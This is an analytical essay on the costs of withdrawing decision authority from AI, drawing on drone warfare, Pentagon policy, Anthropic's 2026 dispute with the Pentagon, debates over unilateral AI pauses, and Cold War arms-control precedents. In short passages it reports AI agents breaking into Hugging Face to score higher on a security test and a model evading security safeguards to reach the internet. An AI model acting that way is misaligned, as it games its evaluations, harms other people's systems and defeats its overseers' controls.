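Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone during its final approach to a target. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's description of long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for this approach. These drones also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. By late 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of AI systems to guide drones, though in only a small part of its fleet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively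 deployed in combat*. The military news site Trench Art reports that short-range attack drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

The most widely cited figures come from Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It puts the success rate at 10–20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way and 70–80% for drones that steer themselves at the end of the flight. Autonomous guidance thus multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to eight, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Breaking Defense (2025), drawing on Bondar's work, uses a factor of three or four.

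These are an analyst's estimates, not the results of a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same jamming. At the time, only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had such guidance. Commanders may have given them to their best crews or saved them for suitable targets, which would inflate the estimates. The software's makers also benefit from high figures. But Ukraine planned to raise the share to half of the drones it bought in 2025, which an army at war would be unlikely to do if the guidance gave no advantage.

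Even the lowest factor implies a large penalty. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones a week and 15 of them hit when pilots steer. If terminal guidance triples the success rate, 45 hit. To match that without the software, the unit would need 300 drones and three times as many piloted flights. An army that gave up terminal guidance while its enemy kept it would have to find those drones and pilots or accept a third of the hits.

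But these hit rates show only what an army would lose by having people steer the drones again, because in most of these systems a person still chooses the target. Russia's Tyuvik drones, for example, strike autonomously after an operator has picked the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War, which titled its mid-2025 review *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Bondar likewise found that Ukrainian systems did not usually find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. The loss from requiring a person to choose every target could be much smaller.

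The distinction between choosing a target and steering to it is less clear in practice. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from about 20 kilometres away, and could not have reached it without AI guidance (The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). If the link fails after a pilot has chosen a target, nobody can call off the attack if the apparent tank turns out to be an ambulance. According to the Ukrainian ministry, the software also identifies military equipment during the final approach, so it helps choose the target as well as steering to it.

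Armies can also improve the human-controlled option. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, so the pilot keeps control to the end. The cable adds weight and limits where the drone can go. Where these drones can do the job, an army can withdraw authority from the software at a much lower penalty than one estimated from the hit rates.

### The argument from speed

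Supporters of military AI often describe war as a contest between decision cycles. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its enemy has responded. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a US Army AI officer writes that shortening this cycle is at the forefront of military research on AI. He also warns that a shorter cycle gives commanders less time to understand the software's recommendations, so they may accept them out of misplaced trust.

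The argument is strong where the time available is the limiting factor, as when missiles arrive in large numbers. It is weaker elsewhere because forces still have to move. A ship that takes six days to reach a war zone gains little from a plan that AI approved an hour sooner.

Speed can also make a war more likely. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examines this risk in a talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, and in an article of the same name. He considers both the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them. A government that expects to lose within hours once fighting begins has a reason to attack first. It may also race to build weapons because it cannot tell how autonomous its rival's are, since two drones that look alike may run different software. But Horowitz also notes that commanders will hesitate to use weapons they cannot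 control.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes how two automated forces could react to each other's moves and start a "flash war" that no one chose. He compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down within minutes. No one can halt two armies the way an exchange halts trading. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) raises the same danger for swarms of autonomous weapons that face each other in a crisis, when a glint of sunlight could be mistaken for a missile launch.

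A simple calculation shows how much one side could reduce the risk of an accidental first shot by acting alone. Suppose two forces confront each other for 30 days, and each side's AI has a 0.1% chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and firing. The chance of an accidental first shot is 5.8%. If people on both sides check each alarm and catch 90% of the false ones, it falls to 0.6%. If only one side does so, it falls to 3.2%. The side that withdrew authority from its AI would also have people who could decide not to answer an accidental shot from the other. But it would respond more slowly to a real attack, and its leaders would have to judge which danger was greater.

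Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, questions whether the faster side ends up safer. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argues that military superiority is not the same as security. Superiority can deter attacks, but complex and opaque new technologies will cause accidents that it cannot deter. Rivals that copy these technologies may also take less care. In terms of the break-even rule, a government that delegates to avoid the penalty *c* raises its own risk *q*. It also encourages rivals to follow, which raises risks it cannot control.

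However, Danzig's argument does not make withdrawal an easy choice, because he expects keeping people in the decision process to bring little benefit, and less over time. The Patriot case partly supports him, since a person gave the order that led to the second shootdown, but that officer did not know what his order would do. The false-alarm calculation assumes that people have the time and information to catch nine errors in ten. If they caught only one in ten, joint withdrawal would lower the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%, which might not be worth any loss of speed.

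*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists many of the same dangers, including accidents and the loss of human "firebreaks" that slow escalation, but suggests that these dangers may change as militaries gain experience with AI. Today's estimate of the penalty could therefore be too high or too low within a few years.

### American and Chinese policy

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defined autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further human intervention (Sauer 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). The January 2023 revision allows such weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of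 them before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including human-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden or saturation attacks, when waiting for a person's approval to fire is most dangerous.

The newer strategy puts much more weight on speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued it on January 9. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This amounts to a claim that *c* is larger than *q*, but the unclassified text gives no estimate of either and doesn't separate missile defence from planning.

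The strategy sets deadlines based on this claim. It calls for the military to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a law, so the board could in principle waive the reviews it requires. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and evaluation now count as operational risks. Under that approach, an officer who wants to withdraw authority from an AI may have to show that doing so is safe, while an officer who delegates faces less scrutiny than before.

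China has said publicly that it favours human control, but in terms that leave it much freedom. At the UN weapons talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its working paper defined these weapons so narrowly that any weapon that could be switched off once started would fall outside the definition. In 2021 China called for weapon systems to remain under human control, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and its armed forces are preparing for it.

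None of these statements shows how much authority Chinese commanders give to AI. An American planner who assumes the worst will estimate a high penalty for withdrawal, and a Chinese planner who reads "speed wins" in the American strategy has reason to do the same.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

A supplier can try to limit delegation by refusing to let a military use its AI for some decisions. Anthropic did so in 2026, and the Pentagon replaced it. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On February 24, Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three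 days, and it refused on February 26.

On February 27, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon said a supplier could not insert itself into the chain of command. Amodei replied that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

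Anthropic's competitors were ready to replace it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts showing that the military also had close relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. After protests from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic lost the contract, but its stand may have influenced the terms OpenAI accepted.

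Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than signing the new deal. In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer said it would need more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The March 6 removal order allowed 180 days, until early September. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the transition of classified work was about 90% complete, with Maven already finished (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By October 5, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

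It is hard to tell what the military lost in those seven months. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to praise the replacements. An unnamed official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. That gap cannot be attributed to the change of supplier, because the government platform he described did not let him build agents or connect AI to his email.

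The refusal did not return any military decision to a person. Maven reportedly used Claude to analyse intelligence and rank targets, which other companies' models now do. If every capable supplier had refused the same use, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limit, build its own model or use a weaker one. Because several suppliers were competing, one refusal caused at most a delay. Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake, and a department that can switch between several will depend even less on any one company's consent.

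Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Only part of that loss is an ordinary competitive penalty, because the ban on dealing with military contractors would have driven away customers who had no objection to Anthropic's terms. A supplier considering whether to refuse a government has to include such retaliation in its estimate. Small companies would probably find it harder to survive than Anthropic, which still managed its record public offering.

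The courts have split over the retaliation. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of two designations and blocked the wider bans. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which was made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, since the company could change how Claude works with each new version. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or be designated a threat.

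On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Until the court rules otherwise, the second designation stands, and any supplier that wants to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons risks the same treatment.

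## Deciding whether to withdraw alone

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms without knowing whether any other supplier would do the same. An organisation that withdraws authority from its AI alone takes a similar risk. It can judge that risk by estimating how many months of slower work would use up its lead and let a less careful rival overtake it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole countries. Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which probably delays development the least. On the second step, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies'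 lead over China's, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

Amodei also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In November he estimated that the leading American companies are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of China. At the top of that range, their lead would allow a delay of one year. Any further delay would require China to slow down too, or the Americans to have some other advantage.

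David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected their requests for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process. He argued that since they are the frontier, they can simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. According to Berkowitz, if they refused, Sacks would take their appeals as an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or as an election-season trick.

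Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a security test. Altman said that OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a company that refuses to slow down by itself isn't necessarily insincere, because it could be in a prisoner's dilemma.

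Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline the companies. Liability makes withdrawing alone more attractive, because a company that pays for the harm its AI does to others saves money by preventing it. Liability works less well against a disaster so large that the company could not pay for it.

A single company also has a smaller lead to lose than a country does. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs one. Even if the company kept up 90% of its closest rival's pace, it would lose that lead within ten months.

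### The American advantage in computing power

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is computing power. Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, assumes that slowing down would be safer. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while people continue to use AI. He estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in research and by several years in computing power for AI, of which it has about nine times as much.

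More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though research doesn't divide neatly into parallel parts. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. These figures nearly fit the square-root rule in Gan's model, where a company needs four times the research computing to do research twice as fast. The table applies that rule to an American company that gives up part of its research computing.

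| Share of its research computing the company uses | Computing compared with a Chinese counterpart | Research speed compared with the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |

The company could therefore use up its lead of a few months on safety and security, then keep level with its Chinese counterpart using less than a third of its own research computing power. Parrack also suggests using twice as much computing power for research as China does, which would lengthen the lead and still leave some for safety.

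He argues that even if faster research doesn't materialise, the United States could still run nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and each puts half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as much as China. The ratio would be 14 if four American companies each matched China's half unit separately, instead of the United States running a single research effort.

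Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow the United States much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that works at full speed but has to stop for two months a year makes the same progress as one that works steadily at 83% speed. Pacing leads to faster progress overall only if it prevents such accidents, which is plausible but hard to test with one company's problems over one summer.

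If the United States slowed its AI development, China would probably slow down too. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* suggests that American companies could coordinate to slow frontier AI development and still preserve their lead, though its author calls this speculation. Suppose the United States has a nine-month lead and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 18 months. If 40% of China's progress comes from copying American work, and that part also halves, China slows to 80% of its original pace and the lead lasts 30 months.

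Theft could also suddenly wipe out the research lead. Parrack wants to use the time gained by pacing to protect American companies from spies, and considers the lead unreliable until those companies are secure. The advantage in computing power is safer from theft, because a spy can copy a model but not a data centre.

### What could undo the computing advantage

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, export controls on chips might fail after the United States had slowed down, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. We can use his figures to estimate how much damage each would do.

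An American company with a fifth of the country's AI computing would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. By the square-root rule, it could do research about 1.3 times as fast as a fully pooled Chinese project, and would need 56% of its research computing to keep pace. Chinese pooling therefore nearly doubles the computing the company must devote to research, but the company could still slow down without falling behind. A company with less than a ninth of American computing could not match the Chinese project even at full speed. American companies could pool their computing too, but that might require the kind of antitrust exemption Sacks opposes.

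A failure of export controls would do more damage. If China tripled its computing power while America's stayed the same, the company with a fifth of American computing would do research at 77% of the pooled Chinese project's speed. Even if Chinese companies did not pool their computing, the American company would be only 1.1 times as fast as a single Chinese counterpart, down from 1.9 times. It would have almost no speed advantage left to give up, and it would already have used up its research lead.

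Parrack's fallback would also be weaker, because the American advantage in AI workers would fall from 9:1 to 3:1. His conclusion therefore depends more on the supply of chips than on exactly how computing power turns into speed. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. The company would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but Parrack's argument also depends on those restrictions.

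A company that accidentally lost its lead might be able to regain it. Suppose AI that is a year more advanced makes research twice as fast. An American company with Parrack's 1.9-fold advantage would still work faster than its Chinese counterpart when up to 11 months behind, so it would catch up. Against a pooled Chinese project, the company in the earlier example could recover from a gap of only about five months. It would also have to notice in time that it had fallen behind, which is difficult if the project is secret.

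Parrack's argument supports a slowdown by the United States as a whole. It offers little support for one American company acting alone, because that company's closest rivals are other American companies that can buy the same chips.

### The case against stopping unilaterally

Many people who fear AI think that a company should stop developing it even if its rivals continue. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued against it in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) seriously must stop even if others keep racing. It also holds that their employees, including safety staff, should quit, and that a country that takes the problem seriously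 should heavily restrict AI even if other countries do not.

Alexander does support a pause by everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which an opponent keeps answering a proposal for a mutual pause as if only one side would pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander calls a global pause Plan A but thinks that it probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes will have to come from the fallback, Plan C.

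In Plan C, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race to get as far ahead of the others as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they agree among themselves to pause, devote all their effort to making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander argues that if the careful companies stop today, they will have no lead to use when it matters most, and less careful companies will build the most dangerous AI. He also argues that SURA would make a global pause less likely.

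Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander and adds an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring training more closely or by waiting when something looks risky, but both take money and time that only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders pause now, the followers catch up and everyone takes bigger risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. He compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

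Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Decker, who expects billions in damage from hacking but not human extinction, might agree with much of that. But a danger far smaller than extinction can still give a company good reason to withdraw authority from its AI.

Saving a lead for later makes sense only if the lead will last. A company that expects rivals to copy its work within months may lose its lead whether it slows down or not. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be under a month, the pause in Plan C would be equally short unless Anthropic's closest rivals paused too.

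### Irving's limited pause

Irving (2026) thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*). In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody follows, it starts training again. The company can define the pause to fit its existing teams, then work with others later on a definition that suits everyone.

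A company that can resume if nobody follows needs a smaller chance of persuading the others to justify pausing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careful company stays in the lead, 40% if it drops out, and 10% if everyone pauses. If continuing has no chance of bringing about a general pause, dropping out for good reduces the danger only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of persuading the others to pause. Now suppose the company resumes when nobody follows, and the risk is then 32% because it has lost part of its lead. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of persuading the others is above about 9%.

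Alexander might reply that even 9% is optimistic, though there is some evidence that individual acts can influence an industry. ABC News notes that the September consensus among AI leaders came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. But the consensus also followed the breach at Hugging Face, and companies that agree in public may still keep racing.

Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until then would never end. This is a good objection to that kind of pause, but Irving's ends when the company sees that its rivals have not followed, which it can observe without solving alignment. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

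A temporary pause does a company little harm only if the company can start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would break the momentum of investment and lead to a long slump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would abandon such a valuable technology for an extremely long time. Both are writing about stopping AI development in general. One company's short pause is much less likely to drive investors away from the whole industry, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay.

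### The moral objection

Mowshowitz thinks that people who find they are helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He does not generally judge actions by fixed moral rules, but thinks that continuing looks evil by such rules. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may fail and the world should prepare for that, but he thinks stopping is compatible with preparing. If a few people quit and warn others of the danger, most of the industry's safety staff will remain, and the warning could help both plans. He admits that the effect on Plan C could be good or bad.

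Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the kind of rule that Plan C follows. He argues that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between honest argument, which works better for people who are right, and violence, which works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence because any company can decide that it is the careful one and that its rivals must not win. If every company does so, they all race at full speed. Buterin has only medium confidence in his argument.

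*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of Alexander's answer. Alexander wants a pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that the companies might not agree, but in that case he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms just because war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

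In one of Pace's other comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

Whether Ukraine or the militia is the better comparison depends on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be. In the example with invented numbers, the risk falls from 40% to 30% if the careful company stays ahead. Most of the danger remains, so Pace's militia fits that case. If the company could reduce the risk to 5%, Alexander's comparison with Ukraine would be much more convincing. To justify racing, companies therefore need evidence about how dangerous their own AI is, as well as how careless their rivals are, and they have an obvious interest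 in judging their own AI safe.

### From pausing development to withdrawing authority

The dispute over SURA is about capability restraint, Carlsmith's (2026) term in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Some of the arguments also apply to withdrawing authority from AI already in use. For instance, Irving's idea of a public, reversible trial suits a retail chain as well as an AI company.

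Decker's advice to save the lead for later is less convincing for withdrawal than for a pause. A company can still pause next year if it doesn't pause now, but withdrawal will probably put an organisation at a greater disadvantage the longer it waits, because its staff lose their skills and AI takes over more of the work.

The benefits also differ. A retail chain that takes purchasing back from its AI avoids the AI's bad orders whatever its competitors do, but if an AI company pauses development, its rivals may build the same dangerous AI a few months later. The moral objection is weak for the retailer because its AI threatens nobody's life, and much stronger for a military or an AI company whose agents can break into other people's systems.

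Parrack's advantage in computing power also helps a country less if it requires human approval. Suppose one country runs 9,000 AI agents, its rival runs 1,000, and each agent makes ten decisions a day. The rival's agents act alone and carry out 10,000 decisions a day. The first country requires approval but has only 100 reviewers, who can each judge 100 decisions a day, so its agents also carry out 10,000. It would need 900 reviewers to use its whole advantage. More chips would help only if the country let its agents handle the harmless decisions alone.

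### A procedure for deciding

An organisation can start by deciding the smallest lead it will accept. If it is six months ahead, wants to stay at least two months ahead, and would work at 80% of its rival's pace during the withdrawal, it can keep the withdrawal in place for 20 months. An organisation with no lead has to decide how much further behind it is willing to fall.

Withdrawing alone is a reasonable choice if the plan fits that budget and most of these conditions hold:

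- The AI's failures would mainly hurt the organisation itself, so the break-even rule can favour withdrawal whatever rivals do.
- The organisation can give the authority back quickly, and has set a date or a measurable loss at which it will reconsider.
- It knows what it will do with the time, such as training staff or fixing the faults that made it distrust the AI.
- Rivals can see the withdrawal and might copy it.

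An organisation should look for a narrower withdrawal, or for partners, if a single slow decision could be fatal, as in missile defence, or if a less careful rival is close behind and that rival's AI could harm everyone. If the people who take over would lack the time or knowledge to refuse a bad proposal, the organisation would lose competitiveness and gain little safety.

After withdrawing, the organisation should compare its lead with its forecast every month. If the lead is shrinking much faster than expected, or rivals have sped up to exploit the gap, the original estimate was wrong. Staff may also start approving nearly everything, including faulty proposals planted to test them, or let the AI act without approval to meet a deadline. More reviewers or a narrower rule might fix that. If the organisation reaches its review date and has done none of the work that the delay was meant to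 allow, it is losing its lead without benefiting from the delay.

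## Withdrawing on condition that rivals follow

An organisation that would lose too much by withdrawing alone can make its withdrawal depend on whether its rivals withdraw too. In a matching offer, it promises to withdraw if they do, and keeps delegating until they start. In a trial withdrawal, it withdraws at once and announces that it will resume delegating unless they follow by a certain date. Irving's limited pause is a trial withdrawal.

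Even in the assurance game, where the two retail chains only need to trust each other, a matching offer is weak evidence of what a chain will do. A chain loses nothing by making the offer, and would make it even if it planned to keep delegating, because it would then get 2 if its rival withdraws and 1 if the rival doesn't. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. The temptation to deceive is greater in the prisoner's dilemma, where the chain would get 5 instead of 1.

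Honest offers can fail too, because two chains that each promise to follow the other will both wait. AI companies are in much the same position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask their own employers to go first.

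A trial withdrawal is more convincing because it costs something. Suppose a chain in the assurance game withdraws for three months, at a cost of 1 a month. If its rival then follows, each chain gains 2 a month for the next two years, or 48 in total. The trial is worth its cost of 3 if the chance that the rival will follow exceeds one in 16, compared with one half when the chain could choose only once. This assumes that the rival would never have withdrawn without the trial, and that the chain's customers come back if it fails.

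A dishonest chain could also run a trial, wait for its rival to follow, and then secretly delegate again. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it would earn 4 a month more than under mutual delegation until the rival noticed. If the rival took a month to notice, the trial would have to last more than four months to make the trick unprofitable. If the rival took a week, a trial of just over a month would be enough. But a longer trial gives the rival more time to profit from delegating alone, and a rival in a prisoner's dilemma will wait until the last day to follow. The trial should therefore be no longer than it takes to convince people.

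When the deadline comes, the chain has to decide whether its rival has followed, and a vague condition can make that impossible. For example, the rival may announce that its buyers now approve "all major orders" without saying what counts as major. If the chain accepts this, it may keep bearing the competitive penalty even though the rival hasn't really followed. If it doesn't, it may end a withdrawal that the rival had partly matched.

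OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the autumn of 2026, but neither delay was clearly a response to the other. OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, while Amodei described Anthropic's delay as proactive, as Lotz reports. Neither company had told the other what it would accept as following suit.

### Osgood's graduated steps

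In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States reduce tension with the Soviet Union through a series of small unilateral steps. He called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The government would announce the series in advance, give a date for each step, and invite the Soviet Union to respond. It would carry out each step on schedule, in a way the Soviets could check, whether or not they had promised anything. It would keep going for a while even if they did nothing.

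No step could weaken the United States' ability to retaliate. If the Soviets reciprocated, the next steps could be larger. If they took advantage, the United States would resist that action with no more force than necessary, then resume the series of steps.

Withdrawing in small steps lets a company find out whether a rival will cooperate while risking less. Suppose a chain in the assurance game thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will withdraw, which is below the threshold of one half. If it takes back all its purchasing for one round, its expected payoff is 1.2, compared with 1.4 if it keeps delegating. Taking back only a quarter reduces the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.05. The threshold is still one half, because the possible gain and loss shrink in the same proportion. But if the rival matches the first quarter, the chain can raise its estimate before it risks the next one.

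A rival can match early steps that give up little, then exploit a later one that gives up more, so the steps should not grow too quickly. Osgood also let the other side choose how to respond, which makes responding easier but harder to recognize. For example, if a chain returns purchasing from AI to its human buyers, a rival might respond by publishing a safety report.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

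On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large nuclear withdrawals without waiting for a treaty. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 long-range missiles due for retirement under the new START treaty. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

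Mikhail Gorbachev replied on October 5. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and to take bombers off alert. He also promised a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

Gorbachev's speech also offered to destroy all Soviet naval tactical weapons and put those of front-line aircraft into storage if the United States did the same. Washington took up neither offer and kept some air-dropped bombs in Europe. This is only one speech, but the steps Gorbachev took without conditions achieved more than his conditional offers.

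Bush risked almost no competitive disadvantage by going first, even if Gorbachev did nothing. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July, and many of the American shells could only have hit countries that were no longer enemies. If Gorbachev followed, the Soviet army would collect thousands of warheads from a country that was falling apart.

Nobody inspected the results, and although satellites can photograph a bomber on a runway, they cannot count the warheads in a bunker. American officials have since accused Russia of breaking some of the promises that Gorbachev and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, made. They estimate that Russia still has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads.

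### The test moratorium of 1958–61

An earlier attempt to stop nuclear tests also began with a unilateral step. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union suspended its tests and said it would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop theirs. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by stopping and convinced few people in Washington. The Americans and the British went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September.

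President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would not resume testing anyway. None of the three countries tested for almost three years.

The Soviet Union and the United States made different promises about nuclear testing. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union complained that one member of the Western alliance was testing while the others held back.

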